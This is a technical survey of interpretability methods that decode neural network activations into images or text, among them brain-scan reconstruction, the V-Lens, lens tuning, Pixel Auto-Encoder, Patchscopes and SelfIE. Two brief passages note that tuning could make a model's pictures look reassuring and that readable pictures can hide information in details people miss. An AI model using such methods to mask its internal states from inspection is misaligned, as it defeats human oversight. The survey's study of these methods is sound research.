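A better test uses an input that goes against the generator's prior, such as a cow on a beach. If the samples show a beach, the generator is very unlikely to have added it on its own. If they show grass instead, either *h* lacks the background or the generator fails to use it. Some of the tests by Bordes and colleagues already work this way. Most photographs in their training set are in colour, so grey samples from a grey input are good evidence that the backbone encodes the lack of colour.

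Comparing representations also helps, because the generators for the backbone and the projector learned from the same photographs and should have similar priors. If the dog's pose stays constant with one generator and varies with the other, the prior can't easily explain the difference. Claims about features that stay constant for every network and every input are most at risk, since the prior alone could explain them.

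### Separating out what the network ignores

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, had earlier drawn the same inference from a different kind of generator, which represents what the network ignores as a separate vector, *v*. They first trained an autoencoder, which compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The code contains both what the network's representation *z* keeps and what it drops. They then trained an invertible network, which can run exactly backwards, to compute *v* from the code and *z*. Training pushes *v* toward the same bell-shaped distribution whatever *z* is, so that *v* holds only what *z* lacks. To make a new image, they draw a random *v*, run the invertible network backwards on *v* and *z* to get a code, and decode it.

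Rombach and colleagues applied this method to FaceNet, a face recognition network, drawing 250 samples for each of 100 photographs at several layers. Pose varied more in samples from deeper layers, which is desirable in a network that identifies people, but glasses persisted at every layer. Many faces have no glasses, so the base rate of glasses probably doesn't explain why they persisted. They also altered one attribute of a face at a time and measured how much FaceNet's output changed. Changing glasses or gender had especially large effects. This second test measures the network's response directly and suggests that FaceNet may fail to recognize people who put on glasses.

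Because *v* is a separate vector, researchers can also hold the ignored details fixed. Rombach and colleagues used an adversarially altered photograph of a Siamese cat, which a classifier labeled "mountain lion". They combined the altered photograph's *z* with the original's *v*. Any difference between the resulting image and the original's reconstruction must therefore originate in *z*, although the decoder still determines what a lion looks like.

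Their results also show that realism is a poor measure of how much information a representation retains. They generated images from successive layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, and measured realism with FID, where lower is better. FID rose only from 23.6 at a middle layer to 27.4 at the final output, which is just a list of class scores. With an older method that returned one image per representation, it rose from 25.2 to 352.6. The older method's images degraded as the representations lost information, while the newer method filled in the missing details and kept producing natural pictures.

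### Sampling texts

*InversionView* (2024) brought the idea to language models, treating the information in an activation as the set of inputs that produce similar activations. Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, extended it to larger models. For a target activation *ẑ*, they give each text *x* a probability

P(*x*; *ẑ*) ∝ *k*(*d*(*z*(*x*), *ẑ*) / ε)

where *z*(*x*) is the activation that *x* produces, *d* is a distance, *k* is a function that falls as the distance grows, and ε sets how close counts as similar. If *ẑ* comes from "John is a doctor", then "Mary is a doctor" might get a high probability and "John hates apples" a low one. One would guess that the activation holds the profession but not the name.

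Random texts almost never produce a representation close to *ẑ*, so Luo and colleagues trained a generator to propose texts that do. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sentences from one task, then froze it and added layers that feed the activation into it. They added noise to the activations during training because the generator otherwise memorized the one sentence that produced each activation.

In one task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". For each of the model's 144 attention heads, Luo and colleagues measured how often a sampled sentence had the same correct answer as the original, which they call the feature consistency rate. Earlier research had already linked the five highest-scoring heads to the model's choice of name. On average, 3.5% of the samples fell outside the permitted distance, compared with 10.2% for *InversionView*,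 but the rate for the worst head was 31.7%.

The base-rate problem applies here too. The generator was trained on sentences in which one person gives something to another, so every sample will describe giving, whether or not the head represents it. The name is a fairer test because the researchers chose names at random, so samples rarely match by chance. Luo and colleagues also tested attributes of cities, such as language and continent, in another model. Many cities share a continent, so those samples will match by chance more often, and a shuffled baseline would measure how often.

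More recently, *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a copy of the target model, Qwen3.6-27B, to write texts that produce a given activation. The reward for each text is how closely the unmodified model's activations on it match the given activation in direction. The training objective is therefore the check that the RCDM paper ran afterwards. Single generated texts reached an average similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the best match in 10 million tokens of web text.

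In another test, a judge read eight texts written for a concept's vector and picked the concept from ten candidates. It was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 19.5% for texts from the copy before fine-tuning and 0% for texts written for a different vector. These controls are good evidence that the texts depend on the vector.

However, the samples are a poor guide to what the activation requires, because the reward favours the best-matching text, which makes the samples similar. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model use sampled texts to describe features, which are directions that another method had found in the model's activations. The descriptions covered only 38% of new texts that activated those features, compared with 71% for descriptions based on web text. The researchers suspect that low diversity made the descriptions too narrow, but choosing more varied samples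 did not close the gap.

### Brain scans: a floor and a ceiling

Researchers who reconstruct pictures from brain scans have the same problem and have measured it more thoroughly. A volunteer looks at photographs in an fMRI scanner, which records activity in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. A regression uses this activity to predict the features an image model would compute for the photograph, and a generator turns those features into a picture. Brain-Diffuser, one such method, uses about 14,000 voxels from the visual areas and produces realistic images.

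Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, measured how much of the scan Brain-Diffuser needs. They compressed the voxels to a few numbers with a linear map and predicted the image features from those alone, fitting both steps together. With 50 numbers, the method kept between 75% and 100% of its original performance, depending on the measure. The 50 numbers were partly redundant, since about 16 dimensions accounted for 95% of their variation, compared with 2,257 for the scans.

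This does not mean that the pictures ignore the brain. Neighbouring voxels overlap in what they record, and the fitting process looks for the most useful combinations. To find out how well the generator does by itself, Mayo and colleagues replaced the scans with random numbers and repeated both the training and the reconstruction. This gave them a floor. For a ceiling, they gave the generator the true features of each photograph, as if the prediction from the brain had been perfect. The approximate results for Brain-Diffuser were:

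| Similarity to the original photograph | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim (modelled on human judgements) | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| CLIP (mainly subject matter) | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| SSIM (local structure) | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 |

These limits change how one should read a score. A CLIP similarity of 0.68 may sound like two thirds of the way to a perfect copy, but it is only halfway between this method's floor and ceiling:

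(0.68 − 0.48) / (0.88 − 0.48) = 0.5

A stronger generator could raise the score without extracting more information from the brain. Mayo and colleagues also tested a method that reconstructs language, but its scores were so close to the floor that varying the number of dimensions revealed much less.

### Spurious reconstructions

The ceilings in the table are well below a perfect match, so the generator loses part of the picture even with the right features. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, saw the same failure when they gave the true features to Brain-Diffuser and to a similar method built on Stable Diffusion. The images had roughly the right subject but looked clearly different from the originals, and better brain data could not fix this. In Brain-Diffuser, one set of features recovered the photographs well, but the CLIP features,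 which mainly capture subject matter, then moved the output away from them.

The predictions of features from brain activity were also poor. For each test photograph, Shirakawa and colleagues checked whether the predicted CLIP features were closer to the true features than to those of any of the 8,859 training photographs. The success rate was nearly 0%. The photographs came from the widely used Natural Scenes Dataset and fell into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, with the same groups in the training and test sets. When the researchers left one group out of the training data, the predictions often failed to identify that group at all.

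A linear regression of this kind can't easily do otherwise. Its prediction is always a weighted sum of the feature vectors in its training data:

*ŷ* = *m*₁*y*₁ + *m*₂*y*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*y*ₙ

The scan affects only the weights *m*, so if the training vectors cover only a few directions, the prediction stays within those directions. In simulations, the regression could identify new groups once the training data contained enough different ones, so the limit comes largely from the data.

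Shirakawa and colleagues also tested the method built on Stable Diffusion with meaningless scans, made by shuffling each voxel's values across the test photographs. The method's creators had generated five images per photograph and presented the one most similar to the original. When Shirakawa and colleagues selected images the same way, the shuffled scans also produced convincing pictures. Brain-Diffuser's creators had not selected images this way.

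A common score hides these failures. It measures how often a reconstruction is closer to its own photograph than to another one from the test set. Suppose the method always gets the category right but guesses within it. With *k* equally common categories, the expected score is

(1/*k*) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/*k*) × 1

For two categories this is 75%, and for 40 it is almost 99%, even though the method recovers nothing about the individual photograph.

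### The case for reconstruction

Other reconstructions are much harder to attribute to the generator. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa, 2025) cites a 2008 experiment in which researchers trained a decoder on brain scans of people looking at 440 random patterns, each a 10-by-10 grid of squares. The decoder reconstructed letters and geometric shapes from new scans. Random patterns almost never look like letters, so the letters could not have come from the training patterns.

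A newer method, iCNN, adjusts an image until its features match those predicted from brain activity. It was trained only on natural photographs but could reconstruct simple shapes with reasonable accuracy. Given scans of people viewing the same shapes, the two diffusion methods produced realistic images that looked nothing like the shapes. iCNN comes from Kamitani's group, which also worked on the critique, so a comparison by other researchers would be useful. However, the ceilings that Mayo and colleagues measured independently support the group's criticism of Brain-Diffuser.

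Reconstruction does not always need a strong prior. Shirakawa and colleagues tried to recover photographs from the true features of VGG19, a 19-layer classifier. Adjusting pixels directly worked reasonably well up to about the 11th layer. Adding a prior that had never been trained on images extended this to the 13th, and a generator trained on natural images extended it to the 15th. Features up to the 13th layer therefore contain enough detail to recover a recognizable picture without a prior learned from images.

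Shirakawa and colleagues still think the diffusion methods are useful for illustrating the subject matter decoded from a scan. Kamitani and colleagues note that researchers have already extended reconstruction to mental images, selective attention and illusions, and suggest that it could one day help clinicians assess hallucinations. In these cases no photograph shows what the person experienced, so a misleading reconstruction is harder to catch. Kamitani and colleagues want researchers to test the generator with true features first, use stimuli unlike the training data, and state how they chose the images they publish.

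## Multimodal models that draw their own hidden states

The brain-scan methods had to fit a regression between the scans and their generator. A text-to-image system needs no such step, because its generator already draws from another network's activations. A text encoder, which is a language model, turns the prompt into one state per token, and a diffusion model draws a picture from those states. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, used this connection to look inside the encoder. They took the states of all the tokens at a middle layer ℓ, skipped the remaining layers, and drew

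image = Diff(norm(*h*ℓ))

where norm is the encoder's own final normalization, which gives the states the scale that the diffusion model expects. Without it, the pictures were meaningless.

In Deep Floyd, one of two systems tested, single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16 of 24, while prompts with two coloured objects were drawn correctly only around layers 20 to 24. Pictures from earlier layers often showed the right objects in the wrong relation. The prompt "A cake on a cloud" produced a cake decorated with a cloud at layer 8 and a cake with clouds for frosting at layer 20. Common animals such as the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8, but rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, appeared mostly near the final layer.

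Toker and colleagues conclude that the encoder retrieves knowledge gradually, but the diffusion model could also explain their results. It was trained to draw from last-layer states, probably with far more images of kangaroos than dik-diks, so it may need a more exact vector to draw a dik-dik. A probe for each animal at each layer would help to distinguish the two explanations. For the prompt "A black bird and a green bear", the images from every layer showed a black bear. Toker and colleagues suspect that the common phrase "black bear" biases the model, but here too the bias could be in either the encoder or the generator.

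Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) applied the method to an image encoder in *Decoding Vision Transformers*. Pictures of the residual stream began to resemble the input around layer 30 of 48, but pictures of single attention heads mostly did not resemble it. The researchers got better pictures of a head by amplifying its output and holding all later components at their values for an image of pure noise. To test whether the encoder uses what the pictures show, they pasted a flower onto photographs and removed the heads whose pictures showed a flower. The encoder's output moved back toward the original photograph, almost as far as when they selected the heads to remove by measured effect. The test used only eight photographs, and they warn that the decoder can add artifacts.

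### Models that both read and draw

A unified multimodal model reads and produces both text and images, so its generator can draw from states that the model computes while answering a question. The encoders in text-to-image systems, by contrast, only read requests for pictures. Braun and colleagues call this method the V-Lens and tested it on six models. Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0 process text and images with the same weights. BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 draw with a second set of weights that attends to the text states. Liquid and Janus-Pro generate images one token at a time, much as they generate text.

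A model that can both answer in words and draw may not use the same knowledge for both. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to give each answer once in words and once as a picture, such as a photo of the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. On world knowledge, BAGEL was right 88% of the time in words and 59% in pictures, while Show-o2 was right 86% and 56% of the time. When the researchers trained BAGEL to call objects by the wrong names, its drawings hardly changed. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports the opposite gap, in which models accurately draw things that they cannot put into words.

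Models draw especially poorly when the picture depends on a reasoning step they haven't written out. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked for pictures such as "the same number of erasers as calculated by 3 - 2". BAGEL scored 0.03 on average across such tasks, but 0.51 when it first worked out the answer in text.

Because of these gaps, the V-Lens may fail to draw something that a state contains, so a missing picture is weak evidence that the state lacks it. But a generator that rarely makes inferences is also less likely to turn "biggest land animal" into an elephant unless the state already contains one. The world-knowledge scores suggest that the generator could sometimes make that inference itself.

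### How the V-Lens carries a state into a drawing

To apply the V-Lens, Braun and colleagues save a state, such as the one at "animal", at the extraction layer, ℓ. They then patch it into the request "a photo of a thing", where it replaces the state at "thing" at the insertion layer, *R*.

A calibration test sets *R* for each model. It takes the states of 12 familiar nouns, such as "spider" and "piano", from the sentence "Yesterday I saw a … on my way home" and inserts each one at the layer it came from. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, then picks a name for each resulting picture from a list of 100. *R* is the latest tested layer with the highest number of correct identifications. In BAGEL, CLIP identified all 12 words at layers 2 to 8 and none from layer 16 on, so *R* is 8.

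Because states at different layers differ in their average and spread, the V-Lens adjusts the state before inserting it:

*x* = *h* − μℓ

*v* = μ*R* + *s* · *Dx* / ‖*Dx*‖

Here *h* is the saved state, μℓ is the average state at the extraction layer over ordinary text, and *x* is the difference between them. *D* multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of its usual spread at the insertion layer to its usual spread at the extraction layer. Dividing by ‖*Dx*‖, the length of the result, keeps only its direction. The factor *s* is the median distance of insertion-layer states from their average, μ*R*. The formula then adds μ*R*.

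Suppose a state has only two coordinates and *x* = (6, 2), with spreads of 2 and 0.5. The coordinates are 3 and 4 spreads from the average. If both spreads at the insertion layer are 1, *Dx* is (3, 4), which has length 5. With *s* = 2.5, the method halves *Dx* to (1.5, 2) and adds μ*R*.

The averages and spreads come from plain text, so the method involves no training on pictures. But it discards the length of *x*, so a state that barely differs from the average ends up as far from μ*R* as any other. A sharp picture therefore does not mean the state represented the object strongly.

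### Objects that the question never names

For their main comparison, Braun and colleagues wrote 72 test questions that describe an object without naming it. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly and read the hidden states of two words in each question at six or seven layers. A question counted as a success if any of these readings showed the object. The V-Lens succeeded on 10 of 35 questions in BAGEL, 15 of 30 in Show-o2 and 8 of 39 in SenseNova-U1, an average success rate of 0.33. The average was 0.03 for writing the same words into the request as ordinary text, 0.25 for copying the state without the adjustment, and 0.11 for using the final normalization from Diffusion Lens.

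The gap between 0.33 and 0.03 is good evidence that the pictures depend on the states, but the comparison slightly favors the hidden states. A hidden state had up to 14 chances to succeed on each question, while a written word had only two because it is the same at every layer. States from unrelated questions, read at the same layers, would have been a fairer baseline.

Two other tests keep the word the same and change its context. In one, Braun and colleagues wrote 30 pairs of questions whose descriptions end in the same word. One pair asks about a huge land animal with a trunk and tusks, and about a whiskered Arctic animal with flippers and long tusks. The V-Lens reads "tusks" in both, and the pair succeeds only if the first picture shows an elephant and the second a walrus. The other test uses 20 words with two meanings, each appearing twice in one sentence, such as a furry bat asleep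 in an attic and a wooden bat among baseball equipment. The table gives the results at the insertion layer. Its last column comes from a separate set of 16 questions about unnamed objects, again counting only the questions the model answered correctly.

| Model | Insertion layer | Description pairs | Words with two meanings | Object shown at the description's last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 8 of 28 | 2 of 30 | 12.5 of 20 | 10 of 15 |
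| Show-o2 | 27 of 28 | 8 of 30 | 15 of 20 | 10 of 15 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 24 of 42 | 4 of 30 | 15 of 20 | 10 of 14 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 9 of 32 | 6 of 30 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 12 |
| Liquid | 6 of 28 | not tested | 12 of 20 | 11 of 13 |
| Janus-Pro | 8 of 30 | not tested | 11.5 of 20 | 4 of 6 |

(The half points arise because each word appears in two sentences, with its meanings in opposite orders.)

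To estimate chance, Braun and colleagues randomly swapped the two intended objects within each pair and rescored the test, 10,000 times. The scores for words with two meanings were far above chance in every model. For the description pairs, the difference from chance was statistically significant in Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0 but not in BAGEL or SenseNova-U1.

The description test is better than that result makes it look. If *n* pairs succeed and none is reversed, a random relabelling does as well as the true labels only when it leaves all *n* unswapped, which has probability (1/2)ⁿ. With BAGEL's two pairs, this probability can't be lower than 0.25. The reported values are 0.25, 0.064, 0.016 and 0.004 for two, four, six and eight pairs, which match the formula. So across the four models, 20 pairs came out right and none came out reversed. The V-Lens usually fails to draw both objects, but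 when it draws both, it assigns them to the correct questions.

Since both questions in a pair end in the same word, the generator's usual associations with that word can't explain both pictures. But the layers after the insertion point could still infer the elephant from a state that holds only its description. BAGEL has 20 layers that could do this. In Show-o2, the state enters at the last of 28 layers, so only that layer and the drawing head could. Show-o2 still did best on unnamed objects, which suggests that its states already represent those objects. For the other models, researchers could put the whole description in the drawing request and measure how often the generator draws the right object without an inserted hidden state.

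### How the researchers judged the pictures

Three models that read images judged each picture without being given the question behind it. In the context tests, they labeled the main subject as the intended object, the alternative, both or neither. A picture counted if at least two judges chose only the intended object, and a state counted if at least two of its three pictures did.

The panel was right on 146 of 156 labelled pictures, including 67 of the 72 with a distracting object in the background. Three people each rated 600 pictures and agreed with the panel on 88% to 95% of them. These checks are careful, but a short list of answers can still help a judge, as the category hint did for GPT-5 in the experiment on Gemma. A judge might call a vague grey animal an elephant because "elephant" is on the list. Braun and colleagues acknowledge their checks can't rule out similar but incorrect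 objects.

### Following an object through the layers

In the 16-question study, Braun and colleagues also read every token after the description, including the formatting tokens that mark the speakers' turns. The pictures changed most clearly with depth in Show-o2. Just before the answer, its pictures showed the unnamed object in 11 of 15 questions at layer 24, 3 at layer 26 and none at layer 27. The researchers had planned in advance to compare layers 24 and 27. As a control, they read the object's name in a plain sentence, which worked for all 15 objects at both layers.

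The control rules out a general failure of the V-Lens at layer 27. The fall fits a shift in the state from the elephant to "Africa" as the model gets ready to write. However, the same pattern appeared, from 11 of 14 to none, when a sentence naming the object came before the question. The pictures therefore can't show whether the model inferred the object or had just read it. Most of the other models never showed the object at this position, and Liquid showed it in at most 4 of 13 questions.

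An object can also appear in pictures drawn from an unrelated token. Braun and colleagues asked Show-o2 to copy a sentence while thinking about a bicycle. At layer 25, all three pictures drawn from the word "the" in the copy showed a bicycle. None showed a bicycle when they asked the model to think about a rose or gave no such instruction. In a wider search over sentences and objects, 97 of 105 successful readings came from the word "the". Because the instruction names the object, these pictures show that the model carries the word forward, which requires no inference.

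Braun and colleagues compared the pictures with three text readouts of the same states: the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, which uses averaged derivatives to map a state to the last layer. At the description's last word and the insertion layer, each readout ranked the object among its ten most likely tokens in at most 4 questions in each of the four models. The V-Lens showed the object in 8 to 10 questions per model. The scoring favours the pictures, because a judge chooses from a few options while a text readout must rank the object's name against the whole vocabulary.

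The text readouts did much better at later tokens and sometimes beat the pictures. At the best later position in HunyuanImage-3.0, the logit lens found the object in 8 of 12 questions, while the V-Lens found it in 1. Neither text nor pictures can reliably replace the other.

### What a missing picture means

The calibration selects layers from which the generator can draw concrete nouns, and the request is for "a thing", so the method suits objects such as elephants and pianos. Braun and colleagues do not claim reliable readings of numbers, relations or abstract ideas, and a state about one of these might still produce a picture of some object.

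Even a concrete object may be missing from the picture. In "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it", the word "it" refers to the sandwich. If "ate" is changed to "lit", it refers to the candle. In 20 such pairs, untrained BAGEL never drew the right object for both versions, although it could often name the referent when asked. The state at "it" may contain the information in a form that the generator can't draw. Or the model may work out the referent at a later token, in which case a faithful picture would omit it.

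Information can also be spread over several tokens. When models read "The car was painted bright red. Later I looked at it", none of their states at "it" produced a picture of a red car. Braun and colleagues then inserted two states, from "red" and "it", into the request "a photo of a plain thing". On new examples, Show-o2 drew the right object in the right colour for 5 of 8 pairs. Replacing the state at "it" with one from a sentence about another object changed the drawn object in 13 of 16 cases.

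### Training a state to give the right picture

Braun and colleagues also trained models so that the picture comes out right, which they call lens tuning. For the sandwich sentence, the target is the model's own drawing of a sandwich, *z*. They mix it with random noise ε, using *t* to set the amount of noise:

*z*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*z* + *t*ε

The generator *f* receives this noisy picture and the drawing request *c*, which contains the state at "it". It tries to predict ε − *z*, the direction from the picture to the noise, and the training minimizes its squared error:

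‖*f*(*z*ₜ, *t*, *c*) − (ε − *z*)‖²

The error falls if the state helps the generator predict a sandwich. The generator and the request stay frozen, so training can reduce the error only by changing how the earlier layers process the sentence. It does this through small adapters, which are extra weights added to those layers.

The researchers compared lens tuning with two other training methods. One trained the model to name the referent in text, and the other trained the state at "it" to resemble the state at the noun. As a control, they ran lens tuning with pictures of an unrelated object. The table gives results on new sentences. "Pictures" is the share of sentence pairs in which both pictures showed the right object, and "naming" is how often the model correctly named the referent.

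| Training | BAGEL pictures | BAGEL naming | SenseNova-U1 pictures | SenseNova-U1 naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 77.9% | 10.8% | 82.9% |
| Naming in text | 2.2% | 97.2% | 15.6% | 97.4% |
| Lens tuning | 86.1% | 73.5% | 94.2% | 91.8% |
| Matching the noun's state | 67.8% | 53.7% | 85.3% | 5.0% |
| Lens tuning, wrong pictures | 0.0% | 48.7% | 0.0% | 60.8% |

The pictures can be right when the answers are wrong, and vice versa. Training BAGEL on text made its answers almost perfect but left its pictures almost always wrong. Lens tuning corrected most of the pictures without improving the answers. After SenseNova-U1 learned to match the noun's state, it drew the right objects for 85% of pairs but almost never named them. The wrong pictures made naming worse, so the answers may depend partly on these states, although the training may simply have damaged them.

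A picture from a tuned model is still evidence about that model's state. Lens tuning worked on nouns that never appeared in training (93% of pairs in BAGEL) and less well on new verbs (70%), so the adapters had learned to put the referent into the state at "it" in sentences they had not seen. The picture doesn't show that the original model kept the referent there. It is also a poor independent check on the tuned model, because training optimized the same reading that the test uses. Someone could use the same procedure to make a model's pictures look reassuring.

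### Whether the trained picture changes the answer

Braun and colleagues ran another experiment on stories in which an object changes. A slice of white bread spends three minutes either in a toaster or in its bag, and the question is whether the bread is now white or brown. They applied lens tuning to the word "bread" in the question, with pictures of either the right or the wrong colour. The models tend to choose the option in one position, so they counted a story only if the model answered correctly with the options in both orders.

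In Show-o2, training with the right pictures raised the share of correct answers on 80 stories from 36.3% to 49.6%, while training with the wrong pictures resulted in 34.6%. This suggests that the content of the pictures matters. However, the wrong pictures cut the share of correct drawings from 52.5% to 27.1% but barely changed the answers. If the answers closely followed the drawings, they would probably have changed more. The gains ranged from 4 to 19 stories across three training runs, and the model was tested on the same stories it was trained on.

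In HunyuanImage-3.0, correct answers rose from 40.0% to 50.8% after training with the right pictures and to 47.5% after training with the wrong ones. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore did not require the right pictures. The training may have helped more generally, for instance by making the model attend more to the object's condition.

Braun and colleagues used a state-transfer test to check more directly whether the trained states affect answers. They used 56 other stories, on which the original Show-o2 gave 41 correct answers. In the original model, they replaced the states of the object's word at every layer with those from a tuned copy, leaving all the weights unchanged. With each of three tuned copies, the number of correct answers rose to between 47 and 49. The swap also transferred 21% to 39% of the tuned copies' gain in preference for the right answer. As expected,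 replacing a model's states with its own changed nothing.

So the trained states carry part of the improvement, but the test doesn't show that the pictured content is responsible. The swap replaces whole vectors, and the researchers did not repeat it with a copy trained on wrong pictures. In another test, they swapped only the state entering layer 27, the one the V-Lens draws in Show-o2. This had almost no effect, with 40 correct answers. The rest of the model can make little use of a state that late, so the effect on answers must come mainly from earlier layers, whose states the pictures did not show.

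### Rebuilding the activation from a picture

A V-Lens picture of an elephant may leave out most of what the state contains, and the method doesn't measure how much is missing. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (Furuichi and Tan, 2026) describes a system whose pictures have to keep that information. It turns an activation from the middle of LFM3-1.7B, a small language model, into a picture of 32 by 32 pixels in 32 colours. A second network rebuilds the activation from the picture alone, and the language model continues from the rebuilt activation.

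The system produced pictures that looked like noise when it was trained only to rebuild activations. Furuichi and Tan then added a second objective, which pushed each picture toward one of 1,613 simple symbols, such as a drawing of a ram. They chose the symbol by comparing the activation with an average activation for each concept. Some pictures became recognizable, but the language model got worse, as measured by KL divergence, which is 0 if the model's next-token predictions stay the same. The divergence rose from 0.118 without the symbols to 0.392 with them, and was 0.971 at the tenth of positions with the strongest push toward a symbol.

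Even the recognizable pictures carried information that people can't see. Furuichi and Tan took the pictures that most resembled their symbols and changed 1% of the pixels, about ten, to random colours. The average similarity to the symbol fell only from 0.898 to 0.880, but the KL divergence rose from 0.653 to 1.385. With 5% of the pixels changed, it reached 3.591. The model's predictions had changed completely, though a person would still see a ram. A system trying to produce a readable picture that also preserves the activation can apparently do both by encoding information in details people don't notice.

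The visible content had some effect too. Furuichi and Tan gave the model "My favorite animal is the" and replaced the picture at the last word with the symbol for a bird. The model's most likely next word changed from "elephant" to "bird". They made 72 such replacements at four positions in three sentences. The new concept's word typically ranked around 1,000th before the replacement. Afterward, it ranked in the top ten in 37 cases and first in 14. This is direct evidence that the model uses the picture, and the V-Lens tests provide no such evidence. But the symbols came from a fixed list, and at half of all positions in ordinary text, the activation did not resemble any of the 1,613 concepts closely enough for the training to assign a symbol.

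## Language models that describe their own hidden states without training

A language model turns hidden states into text whenever it writes, so a suitable prompt is enough for it to decode one of its own states. Two methods from early 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, work this way.

### Patching a state into a new prompt

Ghandeharioun and colleagues give the example of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", which is the source prompt. They ran it through Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, and saved the hidden state at the last token at one layer. They then ran the model on a target prompt, a list of names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East". The list ended with a placeholder, "x". At the same layer ℓ, they replaced the placeholder's state with the saved one:

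*h*(x, ℓ) ← *h*(Wales, ℓ)

The later layers ran as usual, and the model continued the list by describing "x". It wrote "Country in the United Kingdom" when given the state from layer 1 or 2. With the state from layer 5, it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and with the state from layer 6, it named Diana and gave her dates. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that the last token's state gradually takes in the earlier words of the name. The biographical details are weaker evidence of what the state contained, because the later layers could have supplied them.

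One reason to use the model itself is practical, since it doesn't need the labelled examples or fixed list of answers that a probe does. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* that the model that produced a representation may also be well placed to interpret it.

The evidence for that second argument is mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain internal features explained their own features better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. But models often lacked this ability before training, and untrained methods did much worse. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that Vicuna 13B generally described Vicuna 7B's states better than Vicuna 7B did.

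Their early results were still impressive. In one test, they patched a state into a prompt that repeats tokens, to find out which word the model would write next. From layer 10 upwards, this worked better than the logit lens and the tuned lens in all four models. In another test, in GPT-J, they patched the state at a subject's last token into prompts such as "The largest city in x". For 6 of 12 kinds of fact, the output contained the right answer significantly more often than a linear probe predicted it, and for one kind, significantly less often. For companies' chief executives, the rates were 47.8% with patching and 5.0% with the probe.

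This comparison favours Patchscopes. Its answer counted as correct if it appeared in up to 20 tokens of text from any target layer, while the probe made a single prediction and often had fewer than 40 examples in total to learn from. The test also used only facts that GPT-J could already state from the subject's name. A state that identified only the United States would therefore be enough, since the later layers could recall New York.

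Patching also corrected some wrong answers. Vicuna 13B often failed to name the chief executive of "the company that created Visual Basic Script", although it could name both Microsoft as the creator and Microsoft's chief executive when asked separately. Moving the state from the end of that phrase to an earlier position raised accuracy on 46 such questions from 19.57% to 50%. This is a generous estimate, because a question counted as correct if any pair of layers produced the right answer. Still, the result shows that the model can sometimes use the patched state in a further step of reasoning, which a description of the state can't show.

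### How layers and prompts shape the description

States from late layers are harder to read this way, probably because they have shifted toward predicting the next word. Patching into a late layer causes a different problem, because the earlier layers have already processed the placeholder as the letter "x", and the words that follow can still draw on those earlier states. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched in states from "Paris Hilton", Vicuna 13B's descriptions progressed from a pasta to Hilton Hotels to the celebrity over the first six layers. From layer 7 on, it wrote descriptions such as "x is a placeholder". Someone who tested only layer 10 might wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented her.

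The wording of the target prompt can matter less. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) used Patchscopes to measure how strongly a model's states encode each of two candidate answers while it writes. On 100 cases, scores from six other popular prompts correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with the original scores. These scores combine many descriptions, so the high correlations don't show that any single description is stable. Every prompt also runs through the same weights, so the agreement could come from a shared prior. The paper also notes that a description mentioning "Paris" shows that the state encodes Paris, but not that the model accepts it as the answer.

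### A score for each word

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) substituted a hidden state for a message. They gave Llama 2 70B a user message containing five placeholders and began the model's reply with an offer to summarize the message. At layer 3, they replaced the hidden state at every placeholder with the one they wanted to read.

Once the model has written "Mount Everest", it may continue with "is a popular tourist attraction" whether or not the state holds anything about tourism. Chen and colleagues therefore give each word a relevancy score:

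P(word | earlier words, with the state) − P(word | earlier words, without it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Mount" has probability 0.60 with the state and 0.01 without it, for a score of 0.59. If "attraction" has probability 0.70 after "popular tourist" with the state and 0.68 without it, its score is only 0.02, so the word probably came from the prior. But "Everest" might also score low even if the state specifies which mountain, because it is a likely word after "Mount" anyway, so a low score is weak evidence that the content is missing from the state.

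Chen and colleagues also tested SelfIE on 3,400 synthetic passages from text-based games, each with an object in one of two possible conditions. They inserted the hidden state from the object's last mention and asked the model to choose between the two conditions. The model was right about 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, making it about as accurate as a probe trained on 100 examples. Guessing would be right about half the time, so these scores are only 20% to 60% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

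### Explaining features

Researchers have also used the method on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a feature, and many correspond to a recognizable concept. Usually, a larger language model labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) instead inserted the feature's direction into the prompt "What is the meaning of the word X?" and had the model under study answer.

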